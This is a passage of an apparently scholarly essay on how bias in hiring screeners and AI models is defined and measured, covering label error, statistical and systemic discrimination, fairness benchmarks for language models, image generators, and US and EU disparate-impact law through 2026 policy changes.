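Favier and colleagues ran simulations, again with equal groups, and repeated each one ten times. A method that trains the model against a second model trained to predict each person's group performed best when data were mislabelled, but it treated one group worse when people were missing from the data. They had expected another method, which gives some records more weight, to correct for missing people, but it did poorly even at that. They offer only a guess at the reason.

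These experiments are weaker evidence for equality constraints than they may seem, because the researchers built equal base rates into the data. A constraint that pushed a model towards equality was therefore pushing it towards the right answer. With real records, an employer would need some reason to believe that the groups are equal and some knowledge of how the records went wrong.

### Finding out how wrong the labels are

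Defenders of recorded labels can fairly reply that errors may favour either group. A manager anxious to seem fair might rate weak employees from B too generously. If only 25 of B's applicants were qualified and the records listed 30, the screener that follows the records would favour B by 0.05, and an accurate one would have a larger outcome gap, 0.25. Yeom and Tschantz's range from 0 to 1 excludes this case, because α would be 1.25. Favier and colleagues' definition of label bias includes it, along with records that overstate the qualifications of the group already ahead. Knowing that labels are imperfect is therefore not enough to establish which group they harm. But an employer that trusts its records and refuses to check them is also making an assumption, and has no better evidence than its critics.

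The most direct check is to find out the truth for a random sample, as Bana advises employers to do. In the main example, the records list 70 of B's applicants as unqualified, but ten of them can do the job. If the employer gave 35 of the 70, chosen at random, a paid trial, it would expect to find about five good workers, which suggests ten in all. Chance could easily move that estimate to anywhere between four and 16, so a small trial would show that the records miss some qualified people but not exactly how many. To calculate the difference in label error between A and B, the employer would also have to test B's applicants listed as qualified, and A's applicants from both lists.

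When researchers cannot observe the truth, they may be able to compare the label with a measurement that has different faults. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) describes two cases. In Seattle, researchers used surveys and field observation to estimate who was delivering drugs, and found that police were more likely to arrest Black people who delivered drugs than white people who did. Another team measured speeding from mobile phone movements, and found that the number of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after accounting for how much people sped.

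Records can sometimes show that mislabelling alone does not explain a gap between groups. Favier and colleagues invent a data set in which 45 of 63 men and ten of 37 women have the favourable label. Every man with a doctorate has it and no man with only a bachelor's degree does. If mislabelling is equally likely at every level of education, no men were mislabelled, and their true rate is 71 per cent. Two-thirds of the women with doctorates have the label, so at most a third of qualified women can have lost it. The women's true rate is therefore at most 41 per cent, and mislabelling alone cannot explain the gap between the sexes. Many data sets are less conclusive because several combinations of true rates and errors would fit them equally well.

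Another method compares several labels to find the least biased one. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applies a tool called AEquity to Obermeyer and colleagues' problem. The researchers labelled 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half white, by total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. They report that this sample, 3 per cent of the available data, was enough to identify the label that minimised the bias. The method can only choose among labels that someone has already collected.

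An employer whose only label is faulty may do better by giving its model less information. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues imagine two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, because police there catch a larger share of crimes, but a model that predicts arrests will rate the person as more dangerous if it is given the address. They prove that developers should leave out a detail if, among people who are otherwise alike, it goes with a higher label and a lower true value, or the reverse. In hiring, a harsh manager might run the warehouse where most of B's employees work. Including the workplace would then help a model predict ratings but could make it worse at predicting ability.

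Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on a synthetic version of the health data. One model used 150 predictors, including past costs, and the other used 128 that described only current health. Both models predicted future costs, but using the smaller one identified more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases and enrolled more Black patients, however many places the programme had.

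When no check is possible, an auditor can still repeat the calculation over a range of plausible errors. If experts agree that between 35 and 45 of B's applicants are really qualified, an accurate screener would have an outcome gap between 0.05 and 0.15. The screener that follows the records is therefore too hard on B, and one that selects equal shares of both groups is too hard on A, too lenient with B, or both.

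## Whether an accurate difference can still be a bias

Suppose the employer has tested every applicant and found that its records are right. Of the 100 applicants in each group, 50 from A and 30 from B can do the job, and the perfect screener selects exactly those 80 people. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether the 0.20 gap in selection rates is a bias.

Those who say an accurate difference is not a bias can repeat the thermometer argument, that the screener only measures a difference that already existed. On this view, if B's schools are worse, the bias is in the schools, and blaming the screener draws attention away from them.

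People who call an accurate difference a bias usually make one of two objections. Some object that the difference comes from earlier injustice, so a decision that relies on it disadvantages the same people again. Others object that employers rarely know who can do the job, so they rely on the average of the applicant's group instead. Both objections apply to real employers, but only the first applies to the perfect screener, because it measures each applicant's ability and doesn't need group averages.

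### Judging a person by the group's average

Economists call the use of group averages statistical discrimination, and they trace the theory to Edmund Phelps in 1972 and Kenneth Arrow in 1973. In this theory, the employer cares only about profit and considers group membership because it helps predict performance, whereas Becker's employer gives up profit to avoid a group.

Suppose the employer in the running example gives everyone a test that 80 per cent of qualified people and 20 per cent of unqualified people pass, whichever group they belong to.

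| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants who pass | 40 of 50 | 24 of 30 |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 10 of 50 | 14 of 70 |
| Everyone who passes | 50 | 38 |
| Share of those passing who are qualified | 80% | 63% |

If a bad hire costs twice as much as a good hire brings in, hiring someone pays off only if they have at least a two-thirds chance of success. The employer therefore hires all 50 applicants from A who passed the test and nobody from B. The 24 qualified applicants from B who also passed lose the job because of the other people in their group.

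The employer has accurate beliefs about the groups but makes inaccurate decisions. It hires nobody from B, where 30 people are qualified, so its mean error for B is −0.30, while its mean error for A is zero. The outcome gap is 0.50, compared with a base-rate gap of 0.20, because the cut-off turns a moderate difference in the odds into hiring only from A. A defender of the ground-truth definition therefore cannot say that this employer merely passes on a real difference.

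Ignoring group membership would reduce the employer's earnings. If a good hire is worth one unit and a bad hire loses two, hiring only from A earns 40 − 20 = 20 units. Also hiring everyone who passes from the other group adds 24 − 28 = −4 units. The employer would then earn 16 units instead of 20, but 24 more qualified people would have jobs.

Statistical discrimination can also occur when the groups are equally qualified. In an example from Patty and Penn, half of the men and half of the women can do a job, but the test measures women's ability less accurately. Four-fifths of the men with a high score are qualified, compared with three-fifths of the women with a high score. An employer who requires a two-thirds chance that a candidate is qualified hires every man with a high score and no women.

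### Beliefs that make themselves true

In Phelps's theory, the groups differ for reasons unrelated to the employer. In Arrow's, the employer's beliefs can cause the difference, an idea Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury developed in 1993.

Suppose two groups start out identical, and people become qualified by paying for training. The job is worth $10,000 to an applicant. In each group, half the people can train for $3,000 and the other half can train for $8,000. Training raises the chance of passing the test from 20 to 80 per cent. If the employer hires everyone who passes, training is worth 60 per cent of $10,000, or $6,000, so the half who can train for $3,000 will do so.

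Suppose the employer hires this way from A but never hires from B. Members of B then gain nothing from training, so none of them train. The employer is right to believe that half of A is qualified and nobody in B is. Its records contain no errors, and each belief stays true because the employer acts on it. If it had hired the people from B who passed, half of B would have trained and the same policy would have worked for both groups.

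This possibility is awkward for the ground-truth definition, because the truth it measures decisions against depends partly on those decisions. Patty and Penn note, however, that the theory doesn't explain why employers and workers attach different expectations to groups that are otherwise the same. Benson and Lepage (2025) have evidence of one way these differences can begin. Managers who had bad early experiences with Black workers they hired went on to hire substantially fewer Black workers, and the effect lasted. A manager who stops hiring from a group also stops getting evidence that could correct a mistaken impression.

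### Accurate and mistaken beliefs

Phelps and Arrow both assumed that employers' beliefs about groups are correct. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (2019), Bohren, Haggag and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination published in ten leading economics journals. Almost half tested whether discrimination came from dislike or from beliefs, but only seven tested whether the beliefs were wrong.

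A researcher who leaves out this possibility can identify the wrong cause. Suppose applicants take a test scored out of 100. If the test's errors and applicants' abilities are normally distributed and vary equally widely, the best estimate of a person's ability is halfway between their test score and their group's average. An employer who believes group A's average is 70 and requires an estimated ability of 72 therefore requires a score of 74 from A's applicants. The table shows three employers who treat A this way and require a score of 84 from group B.

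| What the employer believes B's average is | Estimated ability required from B | Score that B's applicants need |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 72 | 84 |
| 65 | 74.5 | 84 |
| 70 | 77 | 84 |

The employer in the top row holds both groups to the same standard but thinks B is weaker. The one in the bottom row thinks the groups are equal but demands more from B. A paired audit would find identical behaviour at all three firms. If a researcher then discovers that B's true average is 70 and assumes that employers know this, the only explanation left is that they dislike B, although the employer in the top row may be mistaken about B's average.

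Bohren and colleagues produced this situation in an experiment. Some participants answered a set of questions. Others acted as employers, who saw profiles of 20 of these participants and stated the highest wage they would pay each one. The profiles listed nationality, sex, age and details such as favourite drinks, but not performance. Employers offered Americans less than Indians, and women less than men. The Americans had actually done slightly better than the Indians, though the difference was not statistically significant. An economist who assumed that the employers had accurate beliefs about performance would have concluded that they disliked Americans.

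When the researchers asked the employers what they expected, most of this apparent dislike turned out to come from a mistaken belief that Americans had done much worse. The researchers then told them each group's real average, and the employers changed their later offers in the direction those averages supported. This helps separate ignorance from prejudice, since someone who uses a false belief as cover for dislike has little reason to change after hearing the truth. The task was brief and artificial, so the study doesn't establish how often real employers are mistaken. It does mean that accurate records are not enough to show that a difference in treatment is based on an accurate difference between groups.

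### Differences left by earlier decisions

An employer with accurate beliefs may still rely on a difference that other people's discrimination caused. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024) develop a way to measure this. They define direct discrimination as treating people differently when everything else the decision-maker sees about them is the same, which is what a paired audit detects. Systemic discrimination is the part of a gap that arises because discrimination elsewhere has changed what the decision-maker sees. Total discrimination is the sum of the two.

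For example, suppose groups A and B each have 100 people, all equally able. Earlier employers gave first jobs to 60 people from A and 20 from B. A later employer calls back 60 per cent of the experienced applicants from A and 50 per cent of those from B. Among inexperienced applicants, it calls back 20 per cent from A and 10 per cent from B.

- From A, the employer calls back 36 experienced and eight inexperienced people, or 44 in all.
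- From B, it calls back ten experienced and eight inexperienced people, or 18 in all.
- If it treated B's applicants exactly as it treats A's, it would call back 12 experienced and 16 inexperienced people, or 28 in all.

Total discrimination is 44 − 18 = 26 percentage points, of which 28 − 18 = 10 are direct and 44 − 28 = 16 are systemic. An audit of the second employer would detect only the 10 direct points.

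Bohren, Hull and Imas tested this on American car-industry firms with invented applicants. Among applicants without work experience, those with distinctively white names were 13 percentage points more likely to receive a callback than those with distinctively Black names. Among applicants with one previous job, the gap was only 4 points. But a previous job raised the chance of a callback by 10 points overall, and employers' treatment of beginners makes it harder for Black applicants to get that first job. The researchers estimated that systemic discrimination made up about half of total discrimination in the second round of hiring. That share is less certain than the callback gaps, because they had to use counts of local vacancies and a survey of hiring managers to estimate how often a first callback leads to a job.

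In another experiment, they used language models to write recommendation letters for identical CVs with male and female names. Real hiring managers assigned 21 per cent higher wages to men with letters written for men than to women with letters written for women. When both had the same letter, the difference became insignificant, so almost all of the gap came from the wording of the letters.

People may still rely on a difference when they know where it came from. In an earlier version of *Systemic Discrimination* (2022), the researchers told hiring managers that discrimination had produced the difference in work experience between two sets of CVs. The managers still rated the CVs with Black names and less experience about 20 per cent of a standard deviation lower. The sample was 208 managers, who saw four CVs each (Imas 2023, *Systemic Discrimination Iterated Audit*).

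Whether these results count against an accurate employer depends on what the earlier job did for the people who got it. If it only added a line to their CVs, B's applicants are as able as A's but look less able, and the ground-truth definition already calls the resulting gap a bias. If the job taught real skills, B's applicants are now less able, and an accurate screener will select fewer of them. The two sides disagree only in this second case. The callback experiment cannot distinguish the cases, because employers' responses to invented applicants show how much employers value experience, not whether experience makes applicants more able.

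### Choosing where to start counting

Researchers who want to measure total discrimination must first decide which applicants count as alike. Bohren, Hull and Imas call this choice the reference qualification, and it connects several of the definitions of bias.

| Two people count as alike if they have | Total discrimination is then |
|---|---|
| The same application | The gap that a paired audit measures |
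| The same ability to do the job | The gap in selection rates between equally able people |
| Nothing in common except being in the pool | The whole outcome gap |

They illustrate the choice with an invented example of doctors who recommend cancer screening. One economist gives Black and white patients identical medical files and finds that doctors recommend screening slightly more often for the Black patients. Another has patients tell a nurse identical histories and finds a slight advantage for white patients, because the nurse describes their histories in more serious language. A third compares patients with the same actual cancer status and finds a large advantage for white patients, who more often know their family's medical history. All three are right, because each starts measuring at a different point in the process.

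The last row of the table attributes every difference between the groups to discrimination, which assumes that the groups would otherwise have been the same. The researchers call this an extreme and accept that some differences may arise outside the system they study.

### Statistical bias and societal bias

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish two kinds of bias in data that people often confuse. Statistical bias is a mismatch between the data and the world as it is, which unrepresentative samples and measurement errors can cause. Societal bias is a mismatch between the world as it is and the world as it should and could be.

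A lender's records of applicants' incomes can be complete and correct, and therefore free of statistical bias. But if women earn less because employers underpay them, the records still contain societal bias, and a lender who relies on them may extend that injustice to its loan decisions. Better measurement cannot remove societal bias. Mitchell and colleagues argue that even a perfect measure of crime would reflect unequal social conditions and choices about what counts as a crime.

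The distinction adds a term to the gap identity, since the true base-rate gap is the gap that would exist in a just world plus the gap that injustice has added:

outcome gap = (gap in a just world) + (gap added by injustice) + (difference in label error) + (difference in measured error)

Suppose that 45 of B's applicants would have been qualified if their schools had been as good as A's. The perfect screener's gap of 0.20 is then 0.05 + 0.15 + 0 + 0. The last two terms are zero because the screener makes no statistical mistakes. The 0.15 is the part of the gap due to B's worse schools, and it is what people object to when they call the screener biased.

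That number is much harder to find than a mean error, because no one can observe the applicants B would have had in a just world, and people disagree about what justice requires. Someone might also accept the 0.15 but argue that "bias" should describe whoever caused it. The best reply is that a screener, unlike a thermometer, can change what it measures. Hiring decisions can affect who will be qualified next year, because jobs provide experience and give people a reason to train.

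### Measures that preserve bias

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call a measure "bias preserving" if a program that copies its records without error will always satisfy it. Equal true and false positive rates are an example. They call a measure "bias transforming" if such a program can fail it, as the perfect screener fails statistical parity. They argue that the aims of European non-discrimination law favour bias-transforming measures.

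Wachter and colleagues' main example is the program that assigned A-level grades in England in 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams. It adjusted students' results to match the past results of their schools. A strong student at a school with weak results could therefore receive a lower grade than they deserved, and this happened more often to poorer students and those from ethnic minorities. After protests, the government used teachers' predicted grades instead. Wachter and colleagues argue that this corrected a technical fault but not the inequality that had made some schools weaker.

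The example contains two wrongs. The first is marking down a strong student because of other people at the same school. This is statistical discrimination by school, and it counts as bias under the ground-truth definition because the student's grade was too low. The second is the inequality between schools, which would have remained even if every student had received the right grade, so only this wrong supports the case for bias-transforming measures.

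The names also presuppose that the records contain bias, which people dispute. If the difference between two groups has an innocent cause, a "bias-preserving" measure preserves nothing objectionable. Statistical parity is also a blunt way to undo an injustice, because it requires a gap of zero however much of the gap the injustice caused. In the example where worse schools account for 0.15 of the gap of 0.20, removing their effect would leave a gap of 0.05.

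### Models that describe the world

Language models and image generators raise the same question when they describe people rather than select them. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in text. They measured how much closer the names of 50 occupations were to female words than to male ones. This difference correlated at about 0.90 with the share of women in each occupation in American labour statistics.

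Much of what looked like a stereotype was therefore information about jobs. But the embeddings also placed European-American names closer to pleasant words than African-American names, and no statistic about people with those names could make that association accurate. A high correlation is also a limited defence, because it shows that the occupations are in roughly the right order, but a model that doubled every difference between them would have the same correlation.

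Image generators illustrate the choice of reference point. Suppose 20 per cent of a country's engineers are women, and a user asks each of three generators for 100 pictures of an engineer.

| Women in the 100 pictures | Compared with equal shares | Compared with labour statistics |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 too few | 15 too few |
| 20 | 30 too few | Correct |
| 50 | Correct | 30 too many |

The generator that draws five women is biased by both standards. In 2023, Bloomberg found this kind of exaggeration in the image generator Stable Diffusion. About 3 per cent of its pictures of judges showed women, while women made up about 34 per cent of American judges. A generator can exaggerate by choosing the most likely answer each time. If it always drew engineers as men, it would match 80 per cent of real engineers but would never show a woman engineer. The employer who hired nobody from B made the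 same kind of mistake.

The standards give different results for the other two generators, and the right standard may depend on the user's purpose. A picture of a typical workplace for an economics textbook should probably follow the statistics, while a school that wants to interest girls in engineering has a reason to prefer equal shares. But a request for "an engineer" doesn't include the purpose.

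In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini model from generating pictures of people after it had drawn soldiers of Nazi Germany as people of several races. Google explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The incident shows a limit of equal shares as a standard. Showing varied people is defensible when a user asks for a picture of a doctor, because that request has no factual answer, but a request for a German soldier in 1943 does have one, and Gemini's pictures were inaccurate.

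### Testing whether models recognise differences

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that this failure is part of a wider pattern. They reviewed 37 sets of test questions for fairness in language models, and found that a model could do well on 32 of them by ignoring differences between groups. They divide such tests by what the questions ask for:

- Descriptive questions ask about facts, such as which religious group in a country could more reasonably claim asylum because of persecution.
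- Normative questions depend on values, such as which of two insults does more harm.
- Correlation questions leave it open whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. One example asks a model to complete "The woman worked as".

More than half of the reviewed tests used correlation questions. In most of those, any difference between the jobs given to men and women counted as bias, but four compared the model's answers with real rates in society.

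Wang and colleagues wrote eight new tests, four descriptive and four normative. Each has 1,000 questions where the right answer distinguishes between groups and 1,000 where it treats them alike. They score a model in two ways. Difference awareness is the share of the first 1,000 questions on which the model picks the correct group. Contextual awareness falls when the model distinguishes between groups that it should treat alike:

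contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions where there should be none)

Suppose a model picks the right group 600 times and also picks a group in 200 questions where it should treat the groups alike. Its difference awareness is 0.60 and its contextual awareness is 600/800 = 0.75. A model that answered "neither group" every time would score zero on difference awareness, although many older tests would rate it perfectly fair.

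The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models were better at contextual awareness but no better at difference awareness. Instructions to be unbiased usually reduced difference awareness. In some cases, a model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but after such an instruction it answered that neither sex was. These models are now two years old, so their scores are poor evidence about current ones, but the method would work on any model.

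The descriptive tests are more persuasive than the normative ones, because official statistics, laws or case records can determine the correct answers. The normative tests require agreement with particular values. One question is whether there should be a greater effort to increase the number of Black management analysts, and the answer "no additional effort" counts as wrong when the group is underrepresented. Wang and colleagues accept that people may reject these values, and advise users to choose among the tests instead of averaging them. A government that demands truthful output from a model could use the descriptive tests without endorsing the normative ones.

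When a request leaves the standard open, they suggest asking the user to choose. Turkish uses the same pronoun for men and women, so the same sentence can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor." Google Translate offers both translations instead of guessing from statistics or choosing one itself.

### What evidence could settle

To separate the factual questions from the moral ones, we can ask whether two people who accepted the same numbers would still disagree. Suppose everyone accepted that worse schools account for 0.15 of the running example's gap of 0.20. They could still disagree about whether it is fairer for the employer to make up for the effect of the schools, and no measurement can settle that. If the employer selects 40 people from each group, ten qualified applicants from A lose their places because of an injustice that they may have had no part in. If it selects 50 from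 A and 30 from the other group, the people who went to the worse schools bear the full effect of that injustice.

Several other disputed claims are factual, and researchers could test them.

| Claim | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| Employers rely on accurate averages | Ask employers what they expect from each group, measure how the groups perform, and compare |
| Earlier discrimination caused the difference | Audit the earlier decisions, then measure how much they change later results |
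| Employers' expectations keep a group unqualified | Guarantee to hire by test score alone in some randomly chosen places, and see whether more people train there |
| Selecting more people from B would narrow the gap in ability | Hire a random sample of those just below the bar, and compare them a few years later with those who missed out |
| Pictures of occupations affect who enters them | Show students different pictures at random, and follow the subjects they choose |

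The random hiring trial bears most directly on the thermometer argument. If the people hired from just below the bar were as capable as other employees after two years, while those turned away had fallen further behind, the screener's accurate decisions would be helping create the difference it measures. If the people hired had not caught up, selecting more of them would leave the employer with less capable employees without reducing the gap.

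## Which reference point the law uses

In lawsuits by rejected applicants over hiring tests, American courts have used equal outcomes and ground truth in turn as reference points. If selection rates differ between groups, the employer must justify the test. It can do so with evidence that the test identifies people who can do the job, unless another method would work as well with a smaller gap in selection rates.

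The main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate treatment occurs when an employer treats someone worse because of their group, such as by rejecting one of two CVs that differ only in the name. A disparate impact claim challenges a neutral rule, and the applicant doesn't have to prove that the employer meant any harm.

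### From Griggs to the 1991 Act

The Supreme Court introduced disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma or a pass on a general intelligence test for its better jobs. In that state, 34 per cent of white men and 12 per cent of Black men had finished high school. The lower courts found that the company had not intended to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against it. The Court relied on both the gap and the company's lack of evidence that its requirements were related to job performance. Employees who had never met the requirements were doing the same work well.

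In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Court reviewed an employer's study that compared workers' test scores with their supervisors' rankings of them. The Court found the study inadequate, partly because nobody could tell what the supervisors had been judging. An employer therefore can't rely on a test merely because it predicts a label, since the label also has to reflect the work.

Four federal agencies turned these rulings into the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. The Guidelines contain the four-fifths rule, and they treat any procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. There are three ways to do so:

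- Criterion-related validation uses data to show that scores predict important parts of the work.
- Content validation shows that the test is a sample of the job, such as a typing test for a typist.
- Construct validation shows that the test measures a trait that matters for the job.

A less famous passage of the Guidelines comes close to Cleary's definition of test bias. Under that passage, a test may be unfair if one group scores lower on it but does not perform correspondingly worse on the job.

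In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Court made these cases harder to win. The workers had shown that a salmon company's cannery jobs went mostly to nonwhite people and its other jobs mostly to white people. The Court held that they had to identify the specific practice that caused the gap, and that they, not the employer, carried the burden of persuasion about whether the practice was justified. Congress reversed the ruling on that burden in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. A case now has three steps:

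1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The table shows how courts would probably treat three screeners from the running example, where 50 of group A's 100 applicants and 30 of group B's are qualified.

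| Screener | Selected from A and B | Ratio of selection rates | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50 and 30 | 0.60 | The employer must justify the gap, and it can |
| Tilted | 50 and 20 | 0.40 | B's applicants can point to the perfect screener as a better method with a smaller gap |
| Equal numbers, reached by using group membership | 40 and 40 | 1.00 | There is no disparate impact, but A's rejected applicants can sue for disparate treatment |

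The 1991 Act also forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or to set different cut-offs, by race, sex or another protected trait. This rules out a simple way of equalising outcomes, as well as some corrections that would make a test more accurate. If a hiring test underrated women slightly, as the SAT does, the employer could not lawfully add points to women's scores and would have to change the test for everyone. American law therefore departs from the ground-truth definition when accuracy would require using group membership.

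In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court limited when an employer can discard test results to avoid a racial gap. The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, gave an exam for promotion to captain, which 16 of 25 white candidates and three of eight Black candidates passed, a pass-rate ratio of 0.59. The city feared a disparate impact suit and discarded the results, and candidates who had done well sued. The Court held that the city had discriminated against them by race. An employer can discard results for this reason only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case. The gap alone was not enough, because the city had no strong evidence that the exam was unrelated to the job or that the city had turned down an equally good alternative.

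### Choosing the comparison pool

A court has to decide whom to count in the comparison before it can judge a gap. The standard case is *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). Hazelwood, in the suburbs of St Louis, Missouri, hired 405 teachers over the two school years from 1972 to 1974, and 15 (3.7 per cent) were Black. The federal government accused the district of a pattern of intentional discrimination and used the statistics as evidence.

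| Comparison pool | Black share of the pool | Black teachers expected among 405 hires | Difference from the actual 15, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The district's pupils | About 2% | 8 | 2.4 above expectation |
| Teachers in St Louis County, without the city | 5.7% | 23 | 1.7 below |
| Teachers in St Louis County and the city | 15.4% | 62 | 6.5 below |

The standard deviation measures how much the number of Black hires would vary by chance if the district hired at random from the pool. The Court regarded a gap of more than two or three standard deviations between the expected and actual numbers as hard to attribute to chance. The trial court had compared the Black share of teachers with the Black share of pupils and found no discrimination. The Supreme Court rejected that comparison because the relevant group was people qualified to teach in the local labour market.

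The Court sent the case back to the trial court without choosing between 5.7 and 15.4 per cent. Hazelwood argued that the city of St Louis, which was trying to keep its teaching staff half Black, drew Black teachers away from the suburbs, and the trial court had to work out how far this had distorted the figures. The answer could decide the case, because the district's hiring looked ordinary against one pool and very suspicious against the other. Measuring the gap therefore required a judgement about who was qualified and available.

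Courts must also choose which stage of a selection process to examine. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54 per cent of Black candidates and 80 per cent of white candidates passed a written exam for promotion. The state then promoted 23 per cent of the Black candidates and 14 per cent of the white ones, and argued that this final result excused the exam. The Court disagreed, because a Black candidate who failed an unjustified exam gained nothing from the promotion of others. By the same reasoning, an employer could not excuse a gap in one job with an opposite gap in another.

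European Union law treats indirect discrimination in a similar way. A neutral rule that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. No fixed ratio triggers the inquiry. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women in Britain met a rule requiring two years' service before a worker could claim unfair dismissal. The European Court of Justice doubted that this gap was large enough, but added that a smaller gap could count if it lasted a long time.

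### The federal case against disparate impact

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority. The order describes the theory as a "near insurmountable presumption of unlawful discrimination" wherever outcomes differ, and says that it pushes employers to balance their workforces by race. That description doesn't fit the three steps of the 1991 Act, which let an employer rebut the claim with evidence. The order's defenders reply that this legal defence can still give employers little protection, because many will change their hiring rather than risk a lawsuit.

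The government's fullest legal argument is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026), an opinion that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote for the head of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The office argues that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment by government but not equal results. Because the government may not discriminate by race, it may not pressure employers to do so either. The office sees such pressure in disparate-impact liability, because nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another and the surest way to avoid liability for all those gaps is to hire by race. It concludes that disparate impact is constitutional only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination.

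In the office's view, an employer needs to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. The applicant must prove that the practice itself caused the gap and identify an alternative that is equally effective, including in cost. The office considers aptitude tests, SAT scores, background checks and high-school graduation requirements presumptively job-related. It also considers the Guidelines' validation rules unlawful, and counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements for criterion-related studies alone.

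The argument about incentives is serious, and New Haven's decision to discard its exam supports it. But *Griggs* is a difficult case for the office, because the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The office answers that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination. Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That history plausibly explains why the justices were suspicious, but they did not make suspicion a condition of liability.

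The 1991 Act is a further obstacle to the office's looser test of reasonableness, which comes mainly from *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case. Congress stated that the Act's purposes included restoring the concepts of business necessity and job-relatedness from *Griggs* and the Court's other decisions before *Wards Cove*. Under the office's test, the diploma requirement that Duke Power failed to justify in 1971 would start with a presumption in its favour.

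The opinion opposes equal outcomes, but it also moves away from the ground-truth standard. The Guidelines require an employer whose test produces a large gap to gather evidence that the test works, while the office's reading requires only a plausible link to the job. For the positions where the pymetrics games had adverse impact, for example, the Guidelines would require evidence that the games predict performance at work. The office would probably presume that the games are job-related and leave rejected applicants to prove otherwise. An employer could then use a test without ever finding out that it is wrong about one group more often than the other.

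The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, followed in August. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported the decision and noted that other federal agencies had taken the same position. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* states that the agency had no authority to bring such claims under the two statutes it had used, one on unfair business practices and one on credit. The commissioners also call the four-fifths rule suspect and adopt Justice Clarence Thomas's objection, a legal form of the thermometer argument, that a gap at an institution may reflect differences that arose outside it.

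Two years earlier, the FTC had taken a different position with the Justice Department, the EEOC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Their *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) warned that automated systems can discriminate unlawfully because of unrepresentative data, records of past bias or flawed assumptions by designers. These concerns are mostly about error, so someone who rejects equal outcomes as a standard could still share them.

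### Colorado and New York City

States have taken different approaches, and Colorado's has been the most contested. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes the law Colorado passed in 2024 on AI systems that make or substantially influence important decisions, including hiring. The law required developers and the businesses that used their systems to avoid "algorithmic discrimination", and required those businesses to assess each system's risks in writing. It defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, so it did not require equal selection rates, and a gap that an employer could justify under existing discrimination law did not count.

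Businesses criticised the law, and the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. In April, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to strike it down as unconstitutional, and the Justice Department intervened against the state. The court did not rule on the constitutional claims but paused enforcement because a new bill was likely to replace the law. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026).

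The new law drops the separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and the written assessments. Employers must tell applicants when they use a covered system. After an unfavourable decision, applicants can correct mistaken data and ask a person to reconsider. Colorado's existing discrimination law determines whether the decision was biased, so the new law adds no statistical standard. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) describes the change as part of a wider move from compulsory bias audits towards disclosure. Texas, by contrast, requires proof of intent as well as an adverse outcome.

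Colorado's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that Staney (2026) explains from a recruiter's point of view in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. If a recruiter sees an AI system's score or ranking of an applicant before deciding, the rules presume that the score or ranking materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the recruiter reviewed other substantial information and had the time, expertise and authority to disagree. The presumption bears only on whether the law covers the system, not on whether anyone discriminated. Rejected applicants must receive an explanation within 30 days. If one asks for human review, the employer has 45 days to complete it without using AI.

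*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, argues that obligations should begin at least a year after the final rules. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that this promise would not bind future enforcement.

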